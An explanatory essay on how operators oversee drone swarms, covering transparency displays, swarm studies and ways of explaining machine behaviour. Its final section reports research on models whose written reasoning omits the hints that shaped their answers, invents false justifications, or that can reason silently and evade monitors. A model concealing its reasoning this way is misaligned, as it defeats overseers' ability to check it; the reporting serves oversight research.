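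Plays save work because the software chooses the individual machines, but the operator may not know which ones it has chosen. This usually doesn't matter, but it did in some early shifts, because the software didn't distinguish between real and simulated drones. One commander had orders to launch only simulated ones, and knew that a mistake could endanger the safety staff standing among the real ones. The commander therefore had to pick vehicles from the launch area one at a time, and described this kind of work as feeling "red lined". One of the commanders said that whenever they couldn't rely on automatic assignment, they couldn't split their attention to think about anything at a higher level.

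An operator in a fast engagement could face the same problem. Suppose a play sends five armed drones to search a street, and one turns towards a friendly vehicle. The operator knows the street and the name of the play, but has to find that drone among the five and select it to stop it. The operator also has to find out why it turned to decide whether stopping it is right. Stopping the whole play is quicker, but it also stops four drones that may be doing something useful or protecting someone.

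Some designs let the operator move between levels. Porat and colleagues describe an interface with four modes of control, from manual flying to plays. The people who tested it wanted to use several modes within one task. An operator could then take over one drone while the others continued the play. But the operator would have little idea of what that drone had just been doing and, like the drivers who looked up from their phones, might need many seconds to catch up.

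## What should a display show of a team that coordinates itself?

A screen can show the correct position of every drone in a swarm without showing what the swarm is doing. Suppose 20 drones are searching a town for a missile launcher, and two sites look suspicious, one in the north and one in the south. A drone that finds a promising site radios its support for that site, and other drones may then inspect it and add their support. Once ten drones support the same site, the whole group flies there. Nine now support the northern site, seven support the southern one and four are still searching. One more report in favor of the northern site would send all 20 drones there. An operator looking at 20 accurate icons sees only drones scattered over a town, because the number of supporters and the threshold of ten are not properties of any single drone.

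### Three levels of transparency

The best-known guide to what such a screen should contain is the SAT model, proposed in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) for the US Army Research Laboratory. Transparency here means how well an interface lets a person understand what a machine intends, how it is performing, what it will do next and how it reasons. The model takes Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, which describe what an operator knows, and uses them to describe the information on the screen.

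| Level | What the screen provides | The same level on the town screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | Searching for launcher. North 9, south 7, undecided 4. Next: all move north. |
| 2 | Reasoning, and the constraints on it | Heat source in the north. Southern site borders a no-fly area. A move needs 10 supporters. |
| 3 | Predicted outcome, with its uncertainty | Move likely within 8 seconds. 70% chance of finding the launcher. Three drones will lack the battery to return. |

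The SAT levels are more independent than those in Endsley's model, where each level builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only levels 1 and 3, the proposed action and its likely outcome. That seems reasonable with eight seconds left, but those two levels leave out the evidence for the choice. Suppose that all nine drones supporting the northern site are relying on one drone's reading of a hot bakery roof. Levels 1 and 3 would still look convincing, with nine drones in agreement and a 70% chance of success. Only level 2 could show that all nine depend on a single reading.

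Level 2 is also the hardest to provide for a swarm. The model draws partly on an approach to software design that gives an agent explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. A central planner stores something similar, which a display can show. In the town, no drone stores the group's intention, so the display software has to infer from the drones' reports that the group is about to move north. That inference can be wrong even when every report is correct.

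### Does more information lead to better decisions?

Transparency is meant to help people accept the machine's correct suggestions and reject its wrong ones. It doesn't have to increase trust. Chen and colleagues point out that a clear view of an unreliable system should make its operator trust it less.

A display can make operators more critical of the software's suggestions but slightly less accurate overall. Suppose the software is right in 80 cases out of 100. An operator who accepts every suggestion is right 80 times. A new display helps the operator catch 10 of the 20 bad suggestions, but it also raises doubts that lead the operator to reject 12 of the 80 good ones, so the operator is now right 78 times. The display may still be worth using if a wrong strike is much worse than a missed chance, so an experiment has to count accepted bad suggestions and rejected good ones separately.

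Chen, Barnes and colleagues, who developed the model, report in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) that people performed consistently better across their studies as the agents became more transparent, and also saw transparent agents as more trustworthy. The improvement in performance is the stronger evidence, because higher trust is a good sign only if the agent deserved it.

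Showing more of an agent's reasoning can also backfire. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) examined complacency, the habit of accepting suggestions without checking them. When operators knew little else about their surroundings, seeing the agent's reasons made them less complacent, but extra details that made the situation more ambiguous made them more so.

Extra detail can also take up time. In *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues, 2023), 120 people recruited online directed simulated drones searching a park for casualties. The drones sent back blurry pictures, and the participants judged whether each showed a casualty. One group could also ask for a sharper picture, but a drone then had to fly out and take it.

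That group classified 87% of its pictures correctly, compared with 73% in the other group, and gave higher trust and workload ratings. But it did not find significantly more casualties, because waiting for sharper pictures left time to classify fewer. People also still made the worst mistake, dismissing a real casualty, in 31 of the 37 wrong answers they gave after requesting a sharper picture. They probably asked for help with the hardest pictures, so this does not show that the sharper pictures misled them. Each participant did an easier version with 8 pictures and a harder one with 12, both in eight minutes, and the difference had no significant effect on trust or workload ratings.

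A slower but more accurate judgement may be worth the wait in an eight-minute search. But an operator with six seconds for each object could not wait for a drone to fly anywhere, so a display for fast engagements must have the useful detail ready before the operator asks for it.

### Showing each machine or showing the group

*Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest difference between displays. Participants supervised four groups of 200 simulated drones that worked much like the 20 in the town. Each group searched for the most valuable site within 500 m of its base and moved there once half of its drones supported it. Participants could add support for a site, tell a group to abandon one, or order the move once 30% of the group was in favour.

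One display showed all 800 drones as dots, coloured by what each was doing. The other showed a box for each group instead of individual drones. Each box had a section for each of the four possible states (searching, favouring a site, committed, and moving), and a section grew brighter as more drones entered that state. Each site's symbol showed its value and how much support it had. During the task, participants answered 12 questions about the situation.

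| Average result | Display of every drone | Display of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about what was there | 59% | 92% |
| Correct answers about what it meant | 72% | 88% |
| Correct answers about what would come next | 65% | 90% |
| Value of the chosen sites (range 67–100) | 90.3 | 92.1 |
| Mental demand, as part of the workload score | 19.3 | 23.6 |

Participants understood far more, with statistically significant differences on all three measures of awareness, but the value of the sites they chose was about the same and did not differ significantly. One likely reason is that these groups could reach a decision on their own, which left the operator little to improve. The group display was more mentally demanding, although overall workload was slightly lower. Participants kept more information windows open with it, which Roundtree and colleagues take as a sign that the boxes alone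 did not show enough.

The comparison has two weaknesses. It combines evaluations at two universities, each with 28 people, that used different screens and software. The questions also favoured the group display. People had to say, for example, which groups were investigating site 3, or whether support for site 1 would fall. Someone looking at 800 dots has to work that out, while the group display shows it almost directly. Nobody could have answered a question about one particular drone from the boxes.

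Whether an abstract display works better than individual icons seems to depend on the task. In the earlier studies that Roundtree and colleagues review, abstract displays did worse when people guided a group to a place while avoiding something, but as well or better when people had to recognise a group's structure or when the capacity of the radio link varied. In previous work by Abioye and colleagues, people preferred a heatmap, which shows density as colour, for large swarms, urgent tasks and tracking how much ground the swarm had covered. They preferred to see individual drones when looking for faults.

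Drawing the group as a single shape can mislead the operator when one drone strays. If 19 drones circle a point and the twentieth is 400 m away, their average position moves only 20 m, so a symbol placed there hides the stray drone. An outline around all 20 stretches by hundreds of metres, so the whole group looks spread out. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (Yadav, Jörg and Jain, 2026) describes a similar problem in a study where 24 people in virtual reality used a robot sheepdog to herd a simulated flock of 25. Participants scored an average of 20 when they gave commands based on the flock's outline, such as "go round to the left", compared with 10 when they steered the dog by joystick, and the commands also reduced their workload. But a single stray could distort the flock's calculated centre, so the software left fragments of fewer than three out of the calculation.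 That is sensible for herding, but a weapons display that did the same may leave out a drone that has turned towards a friendly vehicle.

A combined display could show the group as one symbol and draw separately any drone that departs from what the others are doing. The tablet in the 31-person study described earlier does a little of this. It shows all 20 robots, with trapped ones in yellow and disabled ones in light blue. *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with this tablet, more than half of the robots reached the target in nearly 67% of the tasks, and more than half survived in nearly 94%. The study tested only one interface, so how much the colours contributed is unknown. The tablet also has no way to select a single robot, because tapping one in a tight cluster is difficult. An operator with such a display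 might see which drone was going wrong but have no quick way to stop it.

Highlighting exceptions also fails when every drone makes the same mistake. If all 20 classify a school bus as a launcher, the display has no exception to highlight.

People who share a swarm also need to see each other's work. Abioye and colleagues cite an experiment by Patel and Pinciroli with several operators and several robots, in which overlapping responsibilities and a balanced workload improved mutual trust and performance. When responsibilities overlap, one person may notice what another has missed. But sharing can also leave people unsure who caused what, as it did for the two CCAST commanders, so a shared display should show who gave each order.

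### When it is better to wait

A swarm sometimes does better if its operator leaves it alone for a while after an order, so that it can settle. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) call this "neglect benevolence" in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*. The fan-out formulas instead assume that a machine does worse the longer its operator ignores it.

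In the study, 21 participants steered 40 simulated robots around a field to find targets. The main order was a direction of travel, but navigation errors put each robot off by a random angle. Every two seconds, each robot changed its heading to the average of its own and its neighbours', so their headings gradually converged. Each new order introduced new errors, and the headings had to converge again.

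A smaller example shows why this is hard to supervise. Four drones fly in a line, and each can sense only the drones next to it. The operator orders them east, a heading of 90°, but errors put them on headings of 50°, 70°, 110° and 130°. Every two seconds, each drone averages its heading with those of the neighbors it can sense, as the robots did. Sensing works throughout the line in one case, but in the other the two middle drones can't sense each other.

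| Seconds after the order | Headings if everything works | Headings if the middle link has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50°, 70°, 110°, 130° | 50°, 70°, 110°, 130° |
| 2 | 60°, 77°, 103°, 120° | 60°, 60°, 120°, 120° |
| 4 | 68°, 80°, 100°, 112° | 60°, 60°, 120°, 120° |
| 8 | 78°, 85°, 95°, 102° | 60°, 60°, 120°, 120° |

After two seconds the swarm looks disorganised in both cases, and the outer drones' headings are the same in each. Repeating the order at this point makes the healthy swarm start over, while waiting lets the broken one split, and at 100 km/h its two halves move apart by 28 m every second. The right response depends on a link that the icons do not show, so an operator cannot safely make a rule of either correcting the swarm at once or giving it time.

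With a graph of the spread between the outermost headings, the operator could tell the healthy swarm from the broken one after about four seconds. The spread falls from 80° to 60°, 43° and 32° in six seconds in the healthy swarm, but stops at 60° in the broken one. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that displays like this, which show the quantities a swarm is trying to agree on, can improve the timing of people's inputs. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests estimating how settled a swarm is from the time since the last order, how accurately it is holding its direction and how well it is keeping together.

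Waiting can help even when the swarm is heading for the wrong place. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proved this for a class of linear systems and gave a method for calculating the best moment to intervene. Suppose a swarm is heading for a point 100 m away and slows as it approaches, with its speed always equal to the remaining distance divided by 20 seconds. Just after it sets off, the operator decides that it should stop at the 50 m mark instead. If the operator redirects it at once, it needs 20 × ln 50 = 78 seconds to get within 1 m of the new goal. If the operator waits, it reaches the 50 m mark after 20 × ln 2 = 14 seconds and can be ordered to stop there (this idealised model assumes it can stop instantly). During those 14 seconds, the screen shows the swarm heading for the wrong destination while the operator does nothing.

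The 2014 paper says that people have a limited ability to judge the best moment and could use automated help. The 2015 experiment found that they can learn to come close to it. These findings are compatible, but learning takes practice, and an operator in a real engagement may be seeing a formation for the first time.

The benefits of waiting are also less clear for a whole mission than for a single manoeuvre. In one condition, Walker and colleagues delayed both the orders and the returning data by ten seconds. People then gave about 18 orders instead of 28, which kept their swarms better connected but did not make up for the delay. They found 16.7 targets on average, compared with 19.9 without a delay. All these studies measured searching or changing formation. If a swarm is about to attack a friendly unit, however, the operator should stop it immediately, even if the order scatters the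 swarm.

### Showing doubt and old data

To compensate for old data, Walker and colleagues also tested a third version of the display, which drew a pale shadow ahead of each robot to show where it would be when an order given now took effect, up to 20 seconds later. With the shadows, people found 18.9 targets on average. The difference from the version without any delay was not statistically significant, though with 21 participants that doesn't prove the two were equal.

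The shadows extended each robot's present course. That works for robots that move at a constant 0.5 m/s with nobody trying to stop them, because they travel only 10 m in 20 seconds. A drone at 100 km/h covers 556 m in that time and may turn on the way. Its shadow would look just as precise but could be far from where the drone ends up.

A circle that grows with the age of the data better shows where a drone might be. Ten seconds after reporting its position, the same drone could be anywhere within 278 m of that position. But if 20 drones fly 60 m apart, their circles overlap too much to tell apart. One outline around the whole group, with a 278 m margin, would be easier to read and would still let the operator check some useful things, such as whether any of the drones could have reached a friendly position.

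Fading the icons of old tracks takes no extra space, but designers already use fading to mean other things. On both displays that Roundtree and colleagues compared, a paler green meant a less valuable site. Chen and colleagues reprint a design in which an icon's size and opacity represent a vehicle's capabilities and its time to the target. An operator who moves between such displays could take a faint icon for an unimportant object when it marks an old position. The age in seconds, printed beside the icon, is less ambiguous but takes longer to read.

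Confidence figures for individual targets can also mislead a hurried operator about the group. Suppose 20 drones have each picked a target, and the screen shows 95% beside every one. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the group will probably attack at least one wrong target. If all the errors have a common cause, such as the same software flaw, the chance that all 20 are right could be as high as 95%, but the remaining 5% is the chance that all 20 are wrong at once. An operator deciding whether to let the group continue needs a figure for the whole group, and the software can calculate one only if its designers know how the errors are related.

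Little is known about how well people read any of these signs in a few seconds. In the experiments described here, nobody had to judge an uncertain weapons target under time pressure. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on the use of swarms in emergencies, lists as an open question how to present confidence scores so that they support human judgement without replacing it. Chen and colleagues expect every addition to the screen to increase workload, though the software can partly offset this by doing calculations for the operator. The added workload is a reason to show doubt only where it would change what the operator does, such as doubt about a target's identity but not about a few metres in a hostile drone's position.

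### Are swarms harder to oversee than planned teams?

The case against swarms is that, unlike centrally planned teams, they have no plan an operator can check them against, and that orders to them may have unintended effects.

Some swarm researchers accept much of this. Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, write that the decentralisation that makes swarms resilient also makes them hard for people to control. They reply that designers can choose how much influence an operator has. An operator with too little can't correct a mistake, while one with too much can override the group behaviour that made the swarm useful.

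The test used 100 simulated robots that searched for the best of several sites, following rules based on how honeybees choose a nest. Without help, the swarm chose the best site in 34% of 300 runs. In the user study, 36 people guided the swarm by placing beacons on a map to attract robots to those spots. One group could have eight beacons active at once, a second could have only one, and a third had one beacon and software that limited how many robots could respond to it. Each person worked with three maps: a correct one, one that left out the best site and some others, and one that showed the wrong values for most or all of the sites.

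| Runs that ended at the best site | Correct map | Best site missing | Wrong values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight beacons | 6 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| One beacon | 11 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| One beacon with limiting software | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

Overall, people chose the best site in 60% of runs, an improvement on the swarm alone. Eight beacons gave operators strong influence over the swarm, but this worked worst when their map was correct. In four of those 12 runs, the swarm never reached a decision. Operators could cause this by placing beacons so persistently that the robots never met the conditions for agreement. With a bad map, having eight beacons helped, because people explored more and checked what the map showed. The numbers are small, and the amount of influence had a significant effect only in combination with the quality of the map.

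The limiting software had done best with simulated operators, which were computer programs that placed beacons by fixed rules, but it did worst overall with real people. A designer who tests only with simulated operators could therefore choose the wrong controls for a swarm.

The study supports the swarm researchers in one important respect, because operators improved the group's choice without following individual robots. The screen did not show the robots' positions after they left their base, only how many left and returned in each direction and what they had found. But the operators had 16 minutes for each run, and they were looking for a good site, not for one robot about to cause serious harm.

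Ashcraft and colleagues also concede that their participants seemed to spend most of their time persuading the swarm to settle on a site, and that letting the person make the final choice would have saved much of that time with little effect on which site won. In the town, the drones would search and collect support by themselves but wait for the operator's approval before moving north. The operator would then have one clear decision to understand, but making it would delay the move by a few seconds.

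None of these experiments compared how people oversee a planned team and a swarm on the same mission, so the claim that swarms are inherently harder to oversee remains untested. It is probably true that an individual machine's actions are harder to understand in a swarm, since a planner can store the reason for each assignment and a swarm often has no single reason to store. The claim is less convincing when the operator needs to know what the group will do next, because a display can show a count such as "nine of the ten supporters needed", which is as easy to read as most plans and may be more up to date. But that works only for swarms whose rules include something to count. A swarm that steers like a flock of starlings has no votes or threshold, so its operator can only watch where it seems to be going.

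## Can the machines explain what they are doing?

One of six drones searching a road turns back, and the operator wants to know why before sending it on again. It may be low on battery, avoiding an obstacle or following some other part of its software. Under Level 2 of the SAT model, a display should provide this kind of reasoning. A faithful explanation reports what actually caused the turn, while a merely plausible one fits what the operator can see. The two can read alike, and the plausible one may even read better because its writer can choose details that fit together.

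### Where an explanation comes from

The simplest explanation is a plan that the software wrote before the drone moved. A plan to search as far as the bridge and then return explains why the drone turned back, provided that the drone's controller follows the plan and reports every departure from it. In Northrop Grumman's system, a danger behaviour can override a move command, so the plan alone would sometimes be the wrong explanation.

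Controllers that learn their behaviour can also change their intentions too quickly for a stated plan to be of much use. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) tested explanations taken from a two-layer controller, in which the upper layer sets intentions for the lower one. Each intention was fixed for only one time step, so it could be out of date before a person finished hearing it. The paper proposes longer commitments, to make a stated intention "a binding plan rather than a transient sample". Spoken explanations helped people adapt to the agent faster but weakened their sense of partnership with it, apparently because its behaviour did not match what it had announced.

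Software can also summarize a machine's policy, the rule that turns each situation into an action. If the machine learned by trial and error, its policy is usually a neural network that nobody can read directly. A summary is faithful if it matches what the network does over many runs, but it helps an operator understand the machine's current action only if the current situation resembles those runs.

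Finally, a language model (a program that writes text, like the one behind ChatGPT) can read the logs afterwards and write an explanation. This kind of explanation is the easiest to produce but the hardest to trust, because the model works from the logs and not from the controller itself. The explanation is faithful only if the log contains the real cause and the model picks it over other causes that also fit the log.

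### What would operators ask?

Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023), in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, put this question to 26 people who had worked on swarms for at least a year. The online questionnaire described a drone swarm looking for survivors after a hurricane. In one scenario the swarm suddenly stopped on its way, and in another it missed some casualties. The experts suggested reasons for each failure and wrote the questions they would ask to find the cause.

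| Topic | Times experts gave it as a reason | Times they asked about it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the robots | 24 | 18 |
| Routes | 22 | 14 |
| Communication | 19 | 6 |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 |
| Division of tasks | 14 | 8 |
| Design of the swarm | 5 | 6 |

They most often asked how many robots shared a view, such as "How many robots detected the casualties?" They also asked why the robots were taking one route and not another, why one group of robots was better for a task than a second group, and what would happen if the groups swapped. An operator can't answer any of these questions from a list of the robots' current positions.

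Communication and hardware account for 35 of the 100 reasons the experts suspected but only 11 of the 57 questions they asked. An interface that explains things only on request could therefore leave a broken radio link unmentioned, so interfaces should probably report the state of the links without being asked.

The suggested reasons also show how easily people can come up with explanations for a swarm's behavior. One expert thought the stopped drones were charging, another that they were avoiding obstacles, and a third that the faster ones were waiting for the slower ones. All three explanations are sensible, and nothing in the scenario could show which was right.

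Several experts had doubts about explanations in urgent situations. One warned that reading an explanation could delay the operator's reaction. Another thought no explanation might be better than one that didn't match the swarm's current state. A third expected explaining a swarm of 100 to be extremely demanding. Naiseh and colleagues cite an experiment by Mualla and others in which people preferred a filtered selection of the agents' explanations to the full set and understood the swarm better with it. However, the experts were mostly researchers and students, and a drone crew under fire might have different needs.

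### Answering "why didn't the team do X?"

*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) presents a method that can answer some of these questions for a team that has learned its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions in a simulation, receives rewards for good results and gradually adjusts its policy. The paper's example team has one drone and two ground robots. The drone and a ground robot must work together to rescue a victim, both ground robots must work together to remove an obstacle, and any of the three can fight a fire.

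A person first chooses a list of yes-or-no features, such as "robot 2 detects the obstacle". The software then runs the trained team many times and describes each moment by these features alone. It counts how often one description follows another and uses the counts to build a map of the team's behaviour, with a probability on each step. The map for the three robots has 63 states and 577 transitions, which is still far too many to read.

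To summarise the map, the software looks for the most probable path from start to finish. A path's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so giving each step a length of −log(probability) makes the most probable path the shortest one, which the software finds with Dijkstra's algorithm. It then keeps only the moments when a robot completes a task. The result is a chart with three columns: the drone and ground robot 2 rescue the victim, the two ground robots remove the obstacle, and the drone puts out the fire.

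Even the most probable path can be unlikely. The path in the example has seven steps between eight states. If each step had a probability of 0.8, the whole path would have a probability of 0.8⁷, or about 21%, and the team would do something else in about four runs out of five.

For a "why not" question, the software compares the moment the operator asks about with all the recorded moments when the robots did perform the action. It looks for the shortest condition that is true of the first and false of all the others, using a standard procedure for simplifying logic called the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, and puts the result into a ready-made sentence. In this invented example, the operator asks why the ground robots are not removing the obstacle:

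| Moment | Robot 1 detects obstacle | Robot 2 detects obstacle | Drone detects fire | Robots remove obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded run A | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recorded run B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operator's question | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The answer is "because robot 2 does not detect the obstacle". The fire cannot be the reason, since the robots removed the obstacle in run B despite a fire. Without run B, "because the drone detects the fire" would separate the rows just as well, and the software could not identify which was the cause.

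Boggess and colleagues found such coincidences when they adapted an older method designed for single robots. It produced the explanation that the drone rescues the victim when it detects the victim and a ground robot does not detect the fire, although whether the ground robot detects the fire has nothing to do with the rescue. They therefore added a filter that ignores all robots and features except those a designer has marked as relevant to each task. The filter also saves time. With four robots in the search-and-rescue task, the older method found no answer to "when" and "why not" questions within an hour. The new method took at most 31 milliseconds, and under four seconds for a team of 19 in a simulated warehouse.

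The designer's filter makes the answers shorter and usually better, but it can also remove the real cause. If the network had learned to abandon obstacles whenever a fire is in view, the filter would remove the fire from the comparison, and the operator would get an answer about robot 2 instead. The operator would also get the wrong cause if the real one, such as a low battery, were not on the list of features. The paper proves that every step in the map corresponds to a decision the team actually made, but not that the answers give the right cause.

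### Did people understand the team better?

The 2022 study tested the method on 116 people, mostly young adults from university mailing lists. They answered an average of 1.8 of 2 questions correctly with the chart and 0.9 with an animation of the same behaviour. They answered 5.2 of 6 correctly with the filtered explanations and 2.3 with the older method.

These differences are large, but the comparison was with a different explanation rather than with no explanation. The questions took the form "Based on the explanation, does robot III rescue victim A in the above map?" They tested whether people could apply a sentence to a small map with nothing else to attend to, but not whether people would notice a false sentence.

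People's ratings were a poor guide to their understanding. They got half as many questions right with the animation as with the chart, but rated the animation slightly higher for understanding, reliability and trust. The differences in ratings were too small to be statistically significant.

### When nobody knows the order of events

The 2022 method assumes a single policy that has complete information. In many real teams, each machine has its own policy, senses only its surroundings and keeps its own record, and there is no common clock for putting the records in order. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) extends the method to such teams.

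Suppose drone 1 records task A and then task C, and drone 2 records task B and then task C, which the two drones do together. Drone 3 records only task D. The records show that A and B came before C, but not whether A or B came first, or when D happened. The software draws this as a Hasse diagram, in which an arrow connects two tasks only if their order is known. Its written answers likewise state that A and B "must" be complete before C, and that D "may" need to be.

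Such an answer shows where evidence is missing, whereas most of the displays described so far would have filled the gap. This also seems to help people understand the machines. In one study, 20 people answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with separate charts for each machine. In another, 21 people did significantly better on "when", "why not" and "what next" questions when the explanations included the uncertain conditions, and they took no longer to answer.

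The experiments on larger teams are less encouraging. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the answer to a "when" question contained 153 conditions, all worded as "may". Such an answer doesn't overstate what is known, but it is useless to someone in a hurry. Nine search-and-rescue robots with seven tasks produced 100 different diagrams in 100 runs, so there was no typical plan to show. Accurate shared timestamps would presumably turn many of the "may" conditions into definite ones, but the team's behavior would still vary from run to run.

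Developers can use related tools before a team is deployed. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) extracts logical rules from learned behaviour and measures how they change during training, for both single machines and teams. A fixed summary is poorly suited to a team whose rules are still changing when training ends.

### Typing orders to a drone team

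Language models let operators command robots in ordinary sentences, and the robots can reply in sentences too. *SwarmChat* (Eumi, Abbass and Marcus, 2025) describes an early version of this. The operator types keywords, such as "move", "forward" and "patrol", and the software suggests four commands, such as "Move forward and patrol the area". The operator picks one or writes another, accepts or changes the suggested channel (text, voice or manual control), chooses one of three small wheeled robots and sends the order. The robot then reports whether it has carried out the order.

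In one confusing exchange in the published test log, the operator gave the command "run right". One module recorded the decision to execute "run right", but the module meant to recognise the operator's intention returned "Patrol mode activated", and a third gave the context as "Patrol area". Under the system's own rules, a command containing neither "patrol" nor "go" should have produced "General operation". An operator who read only the second module's reply would expect the wrong movement.

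Eumi and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary and leave studies with a range of users for later. They mention high user satisfaction in their summary, but a formula generates the satisfaction level in the log by converting a count from 0 to 3 into a label from "Low" to "Very High". The "run right" command scored "Medium".

*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that needs even less typing. The operator writes one sentence, such as "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire". A language model at the ground station marks places to inspect on an old aerial map and shows them to the operator. Ordinary software then divides the places among up to five drones, and a small model on each drone scores the camera pictures for signs of fire. The operator receives the locations and pictures of possible fires.

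In 255 simulated missions, the drones found the incident 244 times, or 95.7%. But the median mission returned 37 pictures, and in the building-fire missions with three drones, typically only 68% of the pictures showed the fire. At those rates, the operator would look through 25 pictures of a fire and 12 of something else, which would take nearly four minutes at six seconds each. The model on the drone produces only a probability, which doesn't show the operator what in a picture was classified as flames.

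The 11 failures had two causes, but the list of pictures does not show which one applied. In five missions, no drone flew near the incident because the ground-station model had not marked any place there. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident, but the onboard model did not report it. An operator could catch the first problem by checking the marked map before launch, but would have no sign of the second.

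One incident in development shows why a stated plan needs checking against the flight. In a prototype, the language model also wrote the code for dividing up the routes, and one model silently changed the scale of the coordinates, which shifted every route. A description of the mission could still have named the right houses, but a display that drew each drone's actual track over the marked places would have exposed the error as soon as the drones were in the air. The developers reassigned the job of dividing up the routes to fixed software.

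Neither project measured what an operator understood. Sautenkov and colleagues had no human participants and describe everything they write about operators as a hypothesis. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) shows that larger comparisons are possible. It randomly assigned 131 people to get explanations of a computer-made plan from either a language model or fixed templates, and paid them more for better plans. A similar trial with drone crews would also have to ask the crews what the drones were doing.

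### A fluent account with the wrong cause

The six drones on the road make a simple test case. They receive messages through a relay drone above a hill, and each follows a rule that sends it back along its route after five seconds without a message. A language model receives this log:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:02:08 | Drone 4: radio noise above normal |
| 14:02:12 | All six drones: last message from relay |
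| 14:02:17 | All six drones: turning back along route |

The model writes, "The team withdrew to avoid jamming," but no enemy was jamming anything. A gust had pushed the relay drone down behind the hill, and its altitude was in another file that the model did not have. The summary still fits every line the model did have, since there was noise, the messages stopped and the drones left. If the operator believes it, the team will stay away from that stretch of road and headquarters will hear about a jammer that does not exist. An operator who knew the real cause would raise the relay drone and continue the search.

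Reading the account more carefully would not help. The check that exposes it is to replay the controller's software with one input changed at a time:

| Replay | Radio noise | Relay messages | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | Above normal | Stop | Turns back |
| Without the noise | Normal | Stop | Turns back |
| Without the lost link | Above normal | Continue | Flies on |

The lost link, not the noise, made the difference. Jamming could still have broken the link, so someone also has to check the relay drone's altitude. It would also help to know whether the drones could still receive one another on the same frequency, because strong jamming would probably have prevented that.

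A replay needs the same software and inputs, plus any random numbers the controller used, and it is rarely practical while the drones are still flying. For a controller with written rules, it is simpler to record the rule that triggered the action. "Turning back: no relay message for 5 s" takes a few bytes and can appear beside the drone's icon immediately. A neural network has no such rule to record, so replay matters more for learned controllers.

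Another check is to compare the model's sentence with past flights. The sentence implies that the team turns back when radio noise is high. If the drones met similar noise on 30 earlier flights and kept going each time, that rule is wrong. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) automates a similar check by extracting rules from a written explanation of a learned policy and testing whether they are correct.

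### Does a model's own reasoning show what drives it?

A language model can fully disclose how it reached a conclusion about the drones and still be wrong. Researchers have closely studied whether language models disclose their reasoning, but in experiments on agents that write code, use tools or answer questions, not on drone controllers. These experiments are relevant because language models may soon write the accounts that operators read.

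Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) argues that reading these steps can reveal an intention to misbehave, but that the method misses some cases and may not last.

A model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at cases in which the hint changed a model's answer. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications instead of mentioning the hint.

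The low percentages may exaggerate the problem. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. Their argument does not apply to the invented justifications, though.

In March 2026, OpenAI still found its models' reasoning generally easy to monitor. By November, Wang, Low and colleagues, also at OpenAI, expected it to become harder (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). They found that better basic training made models better at solving problems without writing anything down, and that later training could make them better at controlling what they write. They call both abilities imperfect indicators of how hard monitoring will be, since a model that can hide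 its reasoning may not do so.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reached a similar conclusion from its own tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring models possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, one model, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when told to, but the institute gave no figure for how often this happens in ordinary use.

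More explanation can even make a checker worse at finding violations. In an AISI simulation that Exame describes, one OpenAI model looked for violations in the records of another. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. Nobody has explained the difference, the number of records is unknown, and in other experiments the reasoning helped. The checker might have dismissed violations visible in the actions because the reasoning made them sound acceptable. An operator could be misled in the same way, which is an argument for showing the drone's recorded actions before any explanation of them.

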